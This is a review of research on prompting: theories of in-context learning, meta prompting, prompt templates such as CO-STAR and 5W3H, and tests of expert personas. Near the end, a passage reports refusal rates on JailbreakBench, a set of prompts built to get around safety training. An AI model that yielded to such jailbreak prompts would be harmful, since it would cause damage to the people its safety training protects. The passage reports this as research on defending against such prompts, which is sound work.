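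This account can explain why random labels do so little harm. A list of film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", is strong evidence of a sentiment task even if half the labels are wrong. Reversed labels are harder to explain, because the model must already give some probability to a task in which good reviews are "negative". No number of examples can raise a prior of zero. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adapting to reversed or meaningless labels is consistent with Bayesian updating. If the reversed task had a prior of 0.001 and each example were again four times more likely under it, five examples would bring it to about even odds.

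Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's concept could have appeared in the model's pretraining data, so their proof concerns only selection. It shows that selection could be enough to produce in-context learning, but not that real models do nothing else. They also trained small networks on artificial text with hidden concepts. The networks learned in context, and the concept structure was crucial to this.

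Selection and learning are also harder to tell apart when there are very many concepts. If the concepts include every possible straight line, "selecting" the line that fits a few points is what statisticians call learning it. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes models moving between two kinds of behaviour as the variety of their training tasks and the amount of training change. The models behaved either as if choosing among the tasks they had seen in training or as if their prior covered the whole range of tasks, including ones they had never seen.

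GPT-3 can do something similar with numbers. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 matched a standard Bayesian method at linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. It also did better on the last problem in a prompt than on the first, perhaps because the earlier problems had shifted its priors.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) proves a related result for a simplified transformer (the type of network behind these language models) that gives equal attention to all its input. In this model, uncertainty about which type of task the prompt contains shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, much as the odds against nationality shrink by a factor of four in the table. The remaining uncertainty depends only on how difficult the task is.

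However, real language models may not be fully Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study from the same year which found that they violate the martingale property. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian predictor can generate the next example from its own forecast and update on it, and on average its forecast will stay the same. The forecasts of the language models in the study did not, so Bayesian inference is at best an approximation of what they do.

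### In-context learning as gradient descent

Gradient descent trains neural networks by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusting the weights to reduce it. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that a model effectively does this when it reads examples in a prompt, without changing its stored weights.

Their argument concerns attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens. Each earlier token i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both lists of numbers, and the current token has a query q. Attention compares the query with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to the better matches. A softmax normally turns the matches into proportions. Without the softmax and a scaling factor, the output is

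W₀q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (W₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

Here W₀ is the contribution of the question's own tokens, and the sum runs over the tokens of the examples. The examples therefore have the same effect as adding a matrix to W₀. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, it also adds a sum to the weights, in which each term is the product of an error and an input. Dai and colleagues proposed that the values in attention act as the errors. This interpretation is consistent with the algebra but doesn't follow from it, and real models include the softmax that the derivation leaves out.

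They then compared prompting with fine-tuning on six classification tasks, using the same examples for both and models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. To keep the comparison close, they fine-tuned only the weights that produce keys and values, and used each example once. Prompting corrected more than 85% of the wrong answers that fine-tuning corrected. The two methods also shifted the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23. A similarity of 1 would mean an identical direction, and random changes gave about 0.

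The accuracy figures fit the theory less well. On SST2, a sentiment test, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. If prompting were nearly the same process as this fine-tuning, the two scores should not be 19 points apart. Prompting's high accuracy also explains some of the overlap. With the examples in its prompt, the model was right on 91.8% of the SST2 questions that fine-tuning had corrected, about the same as its score on the whole set. On SST5, which has five labels, the overlap was higher than accuracy alone would suggest, at 66.7% compared with an overall score of 45.0%.

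Several papers showed that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent on the examples in its input. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) raised the broader objection that this evidence doesn't show what a model trained on ordinary text does, because it came from weights that researchers had constructed by hand or from models trained only on sequences of example problems. One construction, applied to a model the size of LLaMA-7B, would need more than 99.99% of the numbers in some weight matrices to be zero, and the real model's weights are far less sparse.

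Shen and colleagues also noted that reordering the examples in a prompt can change the answer considerably, whereas order makes no difference in ordinary gradient descent, which averages the error over a whole batch. This argument is weaker against Dai and colleagues, who had trained on the examples one at a time in the same order as in the prompt. But Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B across several datasets, and found that the two changed the model's output probabilities differently. They concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis.

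Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an exact equivalence that doesn't require removing the softmax. Let a be the vector that attention passes to the next layer when the model reads only the question, and a′ the vector when it also reads the prompt. The next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The prompt then has the same effect as changing W by

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

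since (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. For example, let W be the identity matrix, with a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1). Then ΔW is a matrix with a single 1 in its lower left corner, and adding it to W turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). The computer never calculates this change. Context distillation, by contrast, really does move a prompt's effect into the weights.

The equivalence can't show that a model has learned anything, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, even a nonsense prompt and an untrained network. ΔW also depends on the token the model is processing, so one changed network generally can't replace the prompt for every question. Dherin and colleagues show that the changes from successive prompt tokens can be written as gradient steps, but they note that the same is true of any sequence of added changes. They also recover a real step of gradient descent on a regression problem, but only with weights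 they chose themselves and simplified attention.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the formula to every position in the text, to later layers and to a more realistic network design. Its experiments use simple linear regression, and it leaves large language models for later work. Both papers describe exactly how a prompt can act like a change in weights, but they leave open whether a chat model gains a new skill from the prompt.

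### Meta Prompting

Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2023) make a version of the teaching claim for templates without examples. In *Meta Prompting for AI Systems*, they propose replacing worked examples with a general outline of how to solve a type of problem. Their template for competition mathematics includes instructions to begin with "Let's think step by step", set out the reasoning clearly, put the final answer in a box and then state it again. The idea is that this structure conveys a way of reasoning that applies to every problem of the type.

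They describe this in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows between them. Here the objects are types of task and the arrows are ways of turning one into another. One arrow, f, might turn a word problem into an equation, and another, g, might turn the equation into a solution. A functor M translates tasks into prompts and arrows into changes of prompt, and it must preserve the way arrows combine:

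M(g ∘ f) = M(g) ∘ M(f)

The equation means that translating the whole procedure gives the same result as translating each step and joining the translations. This is a rule about how to build prompts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a revised version of the paper that it doesn't imply a model will follow the prompt or answer correctly. Their experiments used a fixed prompt for each test, so they didn't check whether combining prompts works as the equation requires.

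The tests used base models from Alibaba's Qwen family and two sets of math problems, MATH (5,000 competition problems) and GSM8K (1,319 school problems). The templates were compared with chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps.

| Model and test | Chain of thought | Meta Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-14B, MATH | 24.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen-72B, MATH | 35.2% | 46.3% |
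| Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 61.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen-72B, GSM8K | 78.9% | 83.5% |

The larger model's gain on MATH is too big to be explained by the choice of questions, since the 95% interval for its score runs from 44.9% to 47.7%. The model also beat the 42.5% that the paper lists for an early version of GPT-4, although results for other models may come from different prompts and marking software.

The baselines don't show that the template's structure caused the gains. The template also includes the phrase "Let's think step by step" and fixes where the answer appears, which makes the answer easier for a marking program to find. A fairer test would give the same model only the phrase and the instruction to box its answer, and mark both sets of answers with the same software. Such a small cue might be enough, since the single word "Alright," greatly improved a newer Qwen base model's maths score in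 the experiment described earlier. Zhang and colleagues also call for controlled tests that vary the template.

The results also do not show that a way of reasoning carries over between tasks, since MATH and GSM8K had different templates even though both consist of mathematics problems. Some of the templates contain subject knowledge as well as structure. The one for quadratic equations gives the formula for the solutions, which would help a model that could not produce it unprompted.

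The third test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 3, 3, 7 and 7, a solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7. Zhang and colleagues report a 100% success rate on 1,362 puzzles, compared with 74% for Tree of Thoughts, which has a language model explore several lines of reasoning for each puzzle. Their system wrote one Python program that searched for all the solutions. The result shows that the model could write a suitable program when it had a code interpreter, but almost any method with the same tool might have done as well. The revised paper says that the comparison was not made under matched conditions and that the 100% figure needs rechecking against the original files.

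### Other meanings of "meta-prompting"

The term can also mean getting a model to write prompts. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) proposed short "metaprompts" that GPT-3 would expand into a prompt for the task. One was the phrase "This problem asks us to", which led the model to state the aim of a problem before explaining how to solve it.

Zhang and colleagues produced their MATH and GSM8K templates with a more elaborate version, Recursive Meta Prompting. One model proposes an edit to a prompt, a check rejects edits that break the required format, and a model then answers using the final prompt. They use more category theory to track the edits, but it does not guarantee that any edit improves the answers.

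Some developers use the term for a system in which one copy of a model divides up a job, writes instructions for each part, sends them to fresh copies and combines the replies. Because the system runs the model many times and may have one copy check another's work, a better result could come from the extra computation rather than from the wording of any prompt.

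## Full templates tested against one-sentence requests

The best-known prompt templates are checklists with memorable names. They are based on the idea that a request with every part filled in should get a better answer than a single sentence. Many users agree. In *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026), a survey of Chinese students, 59.4% of respondents endorsed using a fixed template, such as role, task and output format.

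### Where the named templates came from

About three months after ChatGPT's release, White, Fu and colleagues at Vanderbilt University described 16 "prompt patterns" in *A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (2023). They borrowed the idea from software engineering, where a pattern is a documented solution to a recurring problem. Each entry names a pattern, explains the problem and lists the statements a prompt needs. For the persona pattern, Vanderbilt University's *Prompt Patterns* gives these as "Act as Persona X" and "Perform task Y". In the flipped interaction pattern, the user tells the model to ask questions until it has enough information to do the job. White and colleagues illustrated the patterns with ChatGPT examples and did not score the answers.

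CO-STAR, which stands for context, objective, style, tone, audience and response, comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) credits it to a prompting playbook that the agency's data science and AI division published in 2023. GovTech's *Mastering the art of prompt engineering with Empower* (2025) gives the example of someone at a non-profit who needs a friendly 350-word mailer on climate change for readers in Singapore.

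RISEN stands for role, instructions, steps, end goal and narrowing (adding constraints). It comes from Prompt Entrepreneur's *Prompt Playbook*, a newsletter for business users whose writer compares the template to training wheels.

### Peng's comparison of six prompts

In *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, Peng (2026) compared CO-STAR and RISEN with one-sentence requests and with his own template, 5W3H. 5W3H has eight parts, most named after a reporter's questions. This is how they might look for a travel guide, based on an example in an earlier paper, *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026).

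| Part | Filled in |
| --- | --- |
| What | A five-day guide to Tokyo with at least five attractions |
| Why | To help people on their first visit to Japan, leaving out closed venues |
| Who | A travel blogger writing for city professionals aged 25 to 35 |
| When | A spring trip |
| Where | A blog, about Japan |
| How to do | Overview, then itinerary, attractions, transport and tips |
| How much | 1,200 to 1,500 words, with a table of costs |
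| How it should feel | Enthusiastic, easy for beginners |

Peng founded Huizhou Lateni AI Technology and created the Lateni platform, which expands a one-sentence request into a 5W3H prompt. The study tested that platform, and Peng did all the work alone. He discloses this in the paper and has published the prompts and scores.

Each of the 60 tasks came in six versions. The simplest was a single sentence. Peng wrote three others by hand, using the 5W3H, CO-STAR and RISEN templates. Another version gave the models a 5W3H specification as raw JSON. For the last, the Lateni platform produced a 5W3H prompt from the single sentence alone, using an Alibaba model to fill in the other seven parts.

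The tasks were 20 travel guides, 20 business analyses and 20 technical explanations. Peng ran them in Chinese, English and Japanese on three models, producing 3,240 answers. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored each answer with a whole number from 1 to 5 for how well it matched what the user probably wanted.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
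| One sentence | 4.778 | 4.656 | 3.956 | 4.463 |
| 5W3H as raw JSON | 4.378 | 4.244 | 3.800 | 4.141 |
| 5W3H by hand | 4.817 | 4.733 | 4.500 | 4.683 |
| 5W3H expanded by AI | 4.994 | 4.833 | 4.961 | 4.930 |
| CO-STAR | 5.000 | 4.972 | 4.961 | 4.978 |
| RISEN | 4.989 | 4.972 | 4.989 | 4.983 |

Raw JSON did worst. In the first paper of the series, *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026), models had sometimes replied to raw JSON prompts with more JSON when the user wanted prose. The AI-expanded, CO-STAR and RISEN prompts all averaged above 4.9. Peng concludes that dividing a request into explicit parts drives the improvement, and that the choice of template matters little.

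### Structure or information

A one-sentence request for a Tokyo guide leaves out most of the parts in the table. The full template specifies the readers' age, the season and the length. A model might write an equally good guide from a plain paragraph with the same facts, but Peng did not test one, so the study can't show how much of the gain comes from structure.

An example in the first paper shows how much the added facts can matter. The task was to design an experiment on psychological training for firefighters. The full prompt, which specified a team of 25, three one-hour sessions a week and a budget of 80,000 yuan, led to a plan that scored 5. The one-sentence request led to a generic plan that scored 3.

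The same paper suggests that templates help most when a request is ambiguous. On business tasks, such as analysing the online education market, the full prompt raised the average from 3.817 to 4.500. On travel tasks, where requests are less ambiguous (most people who want a Tokyo itinerary want roughly the same thing), it lowered the average from 4.800 to 4.533.

The later study contains a partial test of structure, because the handwritten and AI-expanded 5W3H prompts have the same eight parts. In English they scored very differently:

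| English prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence | 4.650 | 4.400 | 4.450 |
| 5W3H by hand | 4.483 | 4.317 | 3.950 |
| 5W3H expanded by AI | 5.000 | 4.933 | 4.967 |

The handwritten prompts scored below the single sentence on all three models, so dividing a request into parts isn't enough to improve the output. The content of the parts, or its wording, must have made the difference. Peng had found the same shortfall in English with three Chinese models, which averaged 4.489 with one sentence and 4.228 with the handwritten prompts. Peng's study ran the one-sentence requests at temperature 0.7 and the rest at 0, but the later study used 0 throughout, so temperature doesn't explain the result.

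Peng's account of the marking is also unclear. He writes in the methods section that the judge received the original task description and the first 8,000 characters of each answer, but among the limitations he writes that it assessed answers to structured prompts against their richer specifications. If so, the judge held the answers to different standards. A detailed specification can raise a score, because the judge can see that the answer has what the user asked for, or lower it, because there is more to get wrong. The cutoff may also have affected scores, since 8,000 characters of English is about 1,300 words and some of the tasks called for as many as 3,000.

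Different standards could also explain the one clear loss for the AI-expanded prompts. With GPT-4o in Japanese, they averaged 4.600, against 4.950 for one sentence. Every travel answer scored 5, but business and technical tasks averaged 4.450 and 4.350. Peng calls this "encoding overhead", meaning that eight parts were more than GPT-4o could handle on complex tasks in Japanese. But the handwritten prompts also had eight parts, and they averaged 4.917. The judge complained about missing figures and visual elements that the longer prompt explicitly requested. The same answer might have scored 5 for a one-sentence prompt that requested neither.

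Scores also cluster at the top of the scale. CO-STAR averaged 4.978, so at least 97% of its answers got a 5. CO-STAR, RISEN and the AI-expanded prompts were statistically equivalent to within 0.2 points, but Peng names this clustering as the study's main limitation.

The ceiling also affects his claim about languages. He reports that structured prompts made scores depend far less on the language, with the standard deviation falling from 0.470 for one sentence to 0.020 for CO-STAR. These figures come from all nine averages (three models in three languages), so they include differences between models. The ceiling also makes the drop almost automatic, since nine averages between 4.95 and 5 can't have a standard deviation above 0.03. Scores for the handwritten 5W3H prompts were further from the ceiling, and their spread between languages grew for every model, from 0.180 to 0.289 for Claude.

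Peng also claims that templates help weaker models most. Moving from one sentence to the AI-expanded prompt raised Gemini's average by 1.006, Claude's by 0.217 and GPT-4o's by 0.178. But Claude started at 4.778 and could have gained at most 0.222. Peng acknowledges this limit but argues that it doesn't explain the pattern, partly because the pattern holds in all three languages. It doesn't hold in English, where GPT-4o gained slightly more than Gemini (0.533 compared with 0.517). Gemini's large gains came in Chinese and Japanese, where its answers to one-sentence requests had averaged only about 3.7.

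### What users reported

Peng also asked 50 people to try the templates on their own tasks with their usual chat model, which for most was DeepSeek or Doubao, another Chinese assistant. Each person sent a one-sentence request, then the AI-expanded prompt unedited, and finally the same prompt after editing it, starting a new chat each time. Average satisfaction rose from 3.16 out of 5 to 3.66 and then 4.04. The average number of conversation rounds needed fell from 4.05 without the template to 1.62 with it.

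Everyone went through the three prompts in the same order. By the time people edited the long prompt, they had already seen two answers to their task and had a better idea of what they wanted. Their satisfaction might have risen even if they had only rewritten their one sentence twice. Peng acknowledges that the design can't separate the template's effect from practice. Having half the participants start with the long prompt would have helped. The sample was also narrow, since Peng recruited through personal networks and social media, and 64% of the participants worked in technology or engineering.

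The comments suggest a benefit that the scores for model answers could not measure. One participant had to design a survey on flood response and did not know where to start, and the template's eight parts helped them work out the survey's purpose, audience and timing. A template can help its user think through a request before sending it, and the headings may well matter for that purpose.

Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, tested a shorter checklist of role or rules, context and answer format on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The basic requests were very vague, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" and "Generate code for user input." Answers to them averaged 5.67 out of 8 on a rubric, while answers to the checklist versions averaged 7.50. Coding scores rose most, from 4.67 to 7.83, because the checklist version specified the programming language and the expected output. The vacation prompt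 gained a budget and food preferences, so here too the template added new information. Ghosh did not test the checklist's parts separately. The people who scored the answers had also run the prompts, so they knew which version each answer came from.

Ghosh included a third approach, in which the model asked one to three questions to fill in missing details before answering. This approach averaged 6.67 overall. Claude scored slightly higher with questions than with the checklist (7.38 against 7.25), while Grok scored much lower (5.50 against 7.38), partly because its final answers sometimes strayed from the task. With so few trials, the difference for Claude could easily be chance.

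### Holding the information constant

Some experiments do test the arrangement of a prompt separately from its facts. *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (2026) describes tests of language models on questions about the timing of events in long streams of documents. The researchers gave the models the same key facts either as a flat list or grouped by event. Both formats helped, but grouping helped more. This is better evidence for structure than Peng's, although grouping also adds some information by showing which people, places and results belong together.

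*The Severance Problem* (2026) reports a test on Claude Sonnet 4 of a form that lists six kinds of fact about the user and marks them as unknown. The form was meant to make the model recognise what information it lacked about the user. Replacing the six names with numbered slots, or keeping them as a plain list with no form, weakened the effect only modestly. Without any version of the form, the model's recognition of missing information fell sharply. Even an empty form can therefore change an answer, at least when the aim is to make a model recognise missing information.

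These experiments changed how information about a situation was laid out or labeled. A law school exam is a different kind of test because each question already contains everything needed to answer it.

### The LSAT with and without a template

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models the multiple-choice questions of the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. All eight were reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before the final answer. Ku compared three prompts:

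| Prompt | System prompt | User message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | None | The question and its five choices |
| Structured | The role of an LSAT instructor with a perfect score, a five-step method, and instructions to think step by step and state the final answer in a set form | The same |
| Letter only | An instruction to reply with a single letter | The same |

For logical reasoning questions, the five steps were to find the conclusion and premises, name the type of reasoning, find its gap or flaw, give a reason for eliminating each wrong choice, and check the selected answer. These steps add no facts about the question. The role and the method always appeared together, so the test can't isolate the effect of the role line.

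Ku's larger set had 1,037 questions from ten older tests. The percentages correct were:

| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
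| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 |

No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, Ku also showed that any differences were smaller than two percentage points, both overall and within each section of the test, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect. The best models had almost no room to improve. The two smallest models had plenty of room but showed no clear gain, though their results varied too much to rule out a difference of a few points.

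Because the older questions could have leaked into the models' training data, Ku also used the April 2025 test, which was released after every model's training cutoff. Again the prompts made no consistent difference, but with only 77 questions, chance could produce large gaps. DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt, 59.7% with the structured one and 70.1% when told to give only a letter. The 17-point gain from the minimal prompt to the one-line letter-only instruction disappeared on the larger set.

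The only hints of an effect in the larger set were lower scores with the structured prompt. On logical reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% with the minimal prompt to 97.5% with the structured one, a difference of about ten questions out of 633. Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 97.8% to 95.9%. Ku ran 16 tests, one for each of two question types on eight models, so one or two results like these could occur by chance.

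Turning off the models' own reasoning had a much clearer effect. This was possible only with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On the larger set, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%. The structured prompt probably did so little because a reasoning model already works through the choices before it answers. The letter-only prompt did no harm because it shortened the reply but left the reasoning in place. Ku did not test whether the structured prompt would restore the lost accuracy with reasoning turned off.

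These results are consistent with Peng's and Ghosh's. An LSAT question has one correct answer and an obvious purpose, so a template has no missing facts to supply or intent to clarify. A template can do more for a market analysis request, which has no single correct answer or obvious purpose.

### When added instructions help or harm

*ReasonLab* (2026) offers more direct evidence on what prescribed steps do. It varied only the prompt in a test on multiple-choice questions. Five techniques beat a direct question by 3.92 to 4.69 percentage points, and none was clearly better than another. They ranged from a single clause of role framing to having the model write three worked examples before answering. All five led the model to reason before it committed to an answer. Repeating the question made the prompt much longer but brought no gain.

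If the template helps by getting the model to reason, most of a long template for such questions is unnecessary. The benefit would plausibly also be smaller in models that reason without being told.

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers compared a prompt full of rules with a simple instruction to think step by step. On GPT-4o, the rules scored higher, 97% to 93%, but the sample was only 100 problems, so the gap could be chance. On GPT-5, the simple instruction scored higher on the full set, 96.36% to 94.00%. This gap is smaller but much less likely to be chance, so the evidence that the rules harmed GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence that they helped GPT-4o.

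*StudentBench* (2026) reports a similar result from a pilot with newer models. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 were used to tutor students for the GRE, an exam for American graduate schools. One prompt told a model how to plan the lesson, and another told a model how to tutor the student in chat. Students' maths scores rose by an average of 14.27 percentage points when both prompts were minimal and 8.85 when both were expanded. Differences between the groups of students may account for some of the gap, because the researchers were using the pilot to choose their prompts and did not randomise students between all the versions at the same time.

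## Telling the model it is an expert

Tests of full templates can't isolate the effect of a role line, because the role comes with other fields. Other researchers have varied the role alone, using lines such as "You are a lawyer."

Telling a model it is an expert could plausibly improve its answers, because its training text includes tax advice from both lawyers and people who half remember a rule. A prompt that resembles the opening of an expert's text should make expert text a more probable continuation. In the Bayesian account described earlier, the role would be evidence for one hidden concept over another. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) gives the popular version of this idea, that a persona activates a more relevant part of the model's knowledge. The argument is weaker for chat models than for base models, because developers have already trained chat models to give good answers without a role.

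The advice spread soon after ChatGPT's release. A popular Reddit guide from June 2023 included the line "Act as a {role}", and researchers reported gains from roles, for example in reasoning. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance, including one that gave the model the role of a coin in a coin-flipping task. Fifteen of the papers tested only OpenAI's models. Some didn't test the model without a role, so they couldn't show that the role caused any gain.

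### No average gain from 162 roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023, published in 2024). They tested nine open-weight models from four families on 2,410 MMLU questions covering 26 subjects. Of their 162 roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others gave it to the audience ("You are talking to a fireman"). The control prompt contained only the question.

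No role did significantly better than the control. Most made no significant difference, and some, such as "ecologist" with Mistral-7B, lowered accuracy. Larger models did not benefit more. More roles lowered accuracy for Llama 3 70B than for the smaller Llama, and none of the 162 roles had a significant effect on Qwen2.5 at either 7 or 72 billion parameters.

Matching the role to the subject, such as using a lawyer role for law questions, raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over roles from other fields. Prompts that gave the role to the audience did slightly better than prompts that gave it to the model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a role works by making the model an expert.

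### Picking the best role afterwards

Zheng and colleagues also scored each question with whichever role happened to work best on it. Accuracy then rose well above the control, which might suggest that the right role exists for each question and the user only has to find it. But some of this improvement would appear even if roles had no useful effect. If a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly under any one role, and its answers under different roles are independent, the probability that at least one of k roles gives the right answer is

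1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that guesses at random among four options is right 25% of the time. If it guesses independently under each of ten roles, at least one guess is right on about 94% of the questions. Real answers vary much less from role to role, so picking the best role for each question inflates accuracy by a smaller amount, but still inflates it.

A user has to pick the role before knowing the answer. Zheng and colleagues tried several ways to choose it, including picking the role whose wording was most similar to the question and training a classifier to predict which roles would succeed. Most methods barely beat a random choice, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse. One method identified the question's field correctly 78.1% of the time, so misjudging the subject doesn't explain the poor results.

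The same problem arises in a milder form when researchers try several roles on a test and report the highest score. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on seven sets of questions and reported gains of up to 44 percentage points from combining an expert role with an instruction to think step by step. To choose a role for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, they tried eight roles on the smaller GPT-4o mini and kept the best. Their algebra test, AQuA-RAT, has 254 questions, so a score of 75% has a standard error of 2.7 points. If all eight roles were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would still be almost 4 points too high on average.

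Khan and colleagues also asked each model to name a suitable role from a description of the test, without showing it any scores. On AQuA-RAT, GPT-4.1 scored 80.3% with no role, 82.7% with the role that had done best on GPT-4o mini, and 68.5% with the role it named itself. GPT-4o named the same role that had scored best, and its accuracy rose from 72.4% to 80.3%.

The 44-point gain came from Google's Gemma 3 12B, which scored 23.2% with the step-by-step instruction alone and 67.3% with a role added. The questions have five options, so 23.2% is close to guessing, yet the same model got more than 85% of the school maths problems in GSM8K right. The marking program looked for the first text in the expected form, such as a capital letter from A to E, so the role may have changed how the model presented its answers more than how many it got right. GPT-4.1 apparently lost 13 points on AQuA-RAT when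 told to think step by step, which also suggests a marking problem.

### Names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues approached the question differently, by setting out what a role ought to do and then checking whether it did. They proposed three requirements:

| Requirement | Example | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An expert role should do no harm | With "You are an expert in math", the model solves at least as many maths problems as with no role | Accuracy with the role minus accuracy without it |
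| Irrelevant details should make no difference | "Your name is Yumi" leaves maths scores unchanged | The same difference, for the worst of 12 names or 6 favourite colours |
| Relevant details should have the expected effect | A role with a college education does better than one with only primary school | How well the ranking by accuracy matches the expected ranking, from −1 to 1 |

They tested nine open-weight models on 21,575 questions across 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles mostly met the first requirement, helping or making no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. When the role named a fairly specific field, such as real analysis for a maths problem, Llama 3.1 70B improved on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. With the narrowest experts, Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of tasks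 and improved on 11%.

A plain line such as "You are an expert in math" brought no significant gain on average across models and tasks. Roles that another model wrote for each question did, if they were specific enough. But such a role can contain advice as well as an identity. In one task, the model had to answer from a passage that contradicted real-world facts, and a sample role described an expert in applying information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". That description includes the rule of the task, and the same words might have worked as well in a plain instruction.

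Irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, significantly changed accuracy on between 14% and 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and usually lowered it. The largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. Taking the worst of 12 names exaggerates the harm, for the same reason that taking the best of many roles exaggerates the benefit. But names and colours also lowered accuracy on average, so chance can't be the whole explanation.

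Relevant details had weak effects. Each step up in education raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, and each step towards a narrower specialism raised it by 0.8. The researchers also tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes, or to answer without the role first and then revise the answer in the role. This made the models with at least 70 billion parameters less sensitive to names and colours, but it made the smaller ones worse.

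### Lower accuracy and more refusals

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, argue that the mixed results come from combining different kinds of task. They tested six open-weight models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and wrote each role at three lengths, from a bare label such as "You are a mathematician" to a description of about 150 tokens covering the expert's training, habits and priorities.

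On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with the shortest role and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, which was scored by a model judge, adding a role raised scores for extraction (pulling facts out of a text) by 0.65 points and for science and engineering by 0.60, but lowered the coding score by 0.65. In one maths question, Mistral-7B had to give the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but when told it was a rigorous mathematician, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3 instead of one.

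A "safety monitor" role made models refuse more harmful requests. Hu and colleagues tested it on 79 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set designed to get around safety training, and refusals rose from 53.2% to 70.9%, an increase of 14. The long version of the role includes a direct instruction to keep firm boundaries against harmful content. The short version, "You are a safety monitor", lacks this instruction and produced half the gain.

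Results for the individual models are less consistent. The last two in the table are small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The refusal figures are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | MMLU: no role | MMLU: role | MT-Bench: no role | MT-Bench: role | Refusals: no role | Refusals: role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 | 60.3% | 67.3% |
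| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 | 52.9% | 62.0% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MMLU accuracy fell for every model, but some of the drop may come from the scoring. Software compared the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token and counted the most probable one as the answer, so the models did not write answers themselves. With a role, Llama's score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Losing access to relevant knowledge should not push a model's score below chance, so the role probably biased Llama towards particular letters.

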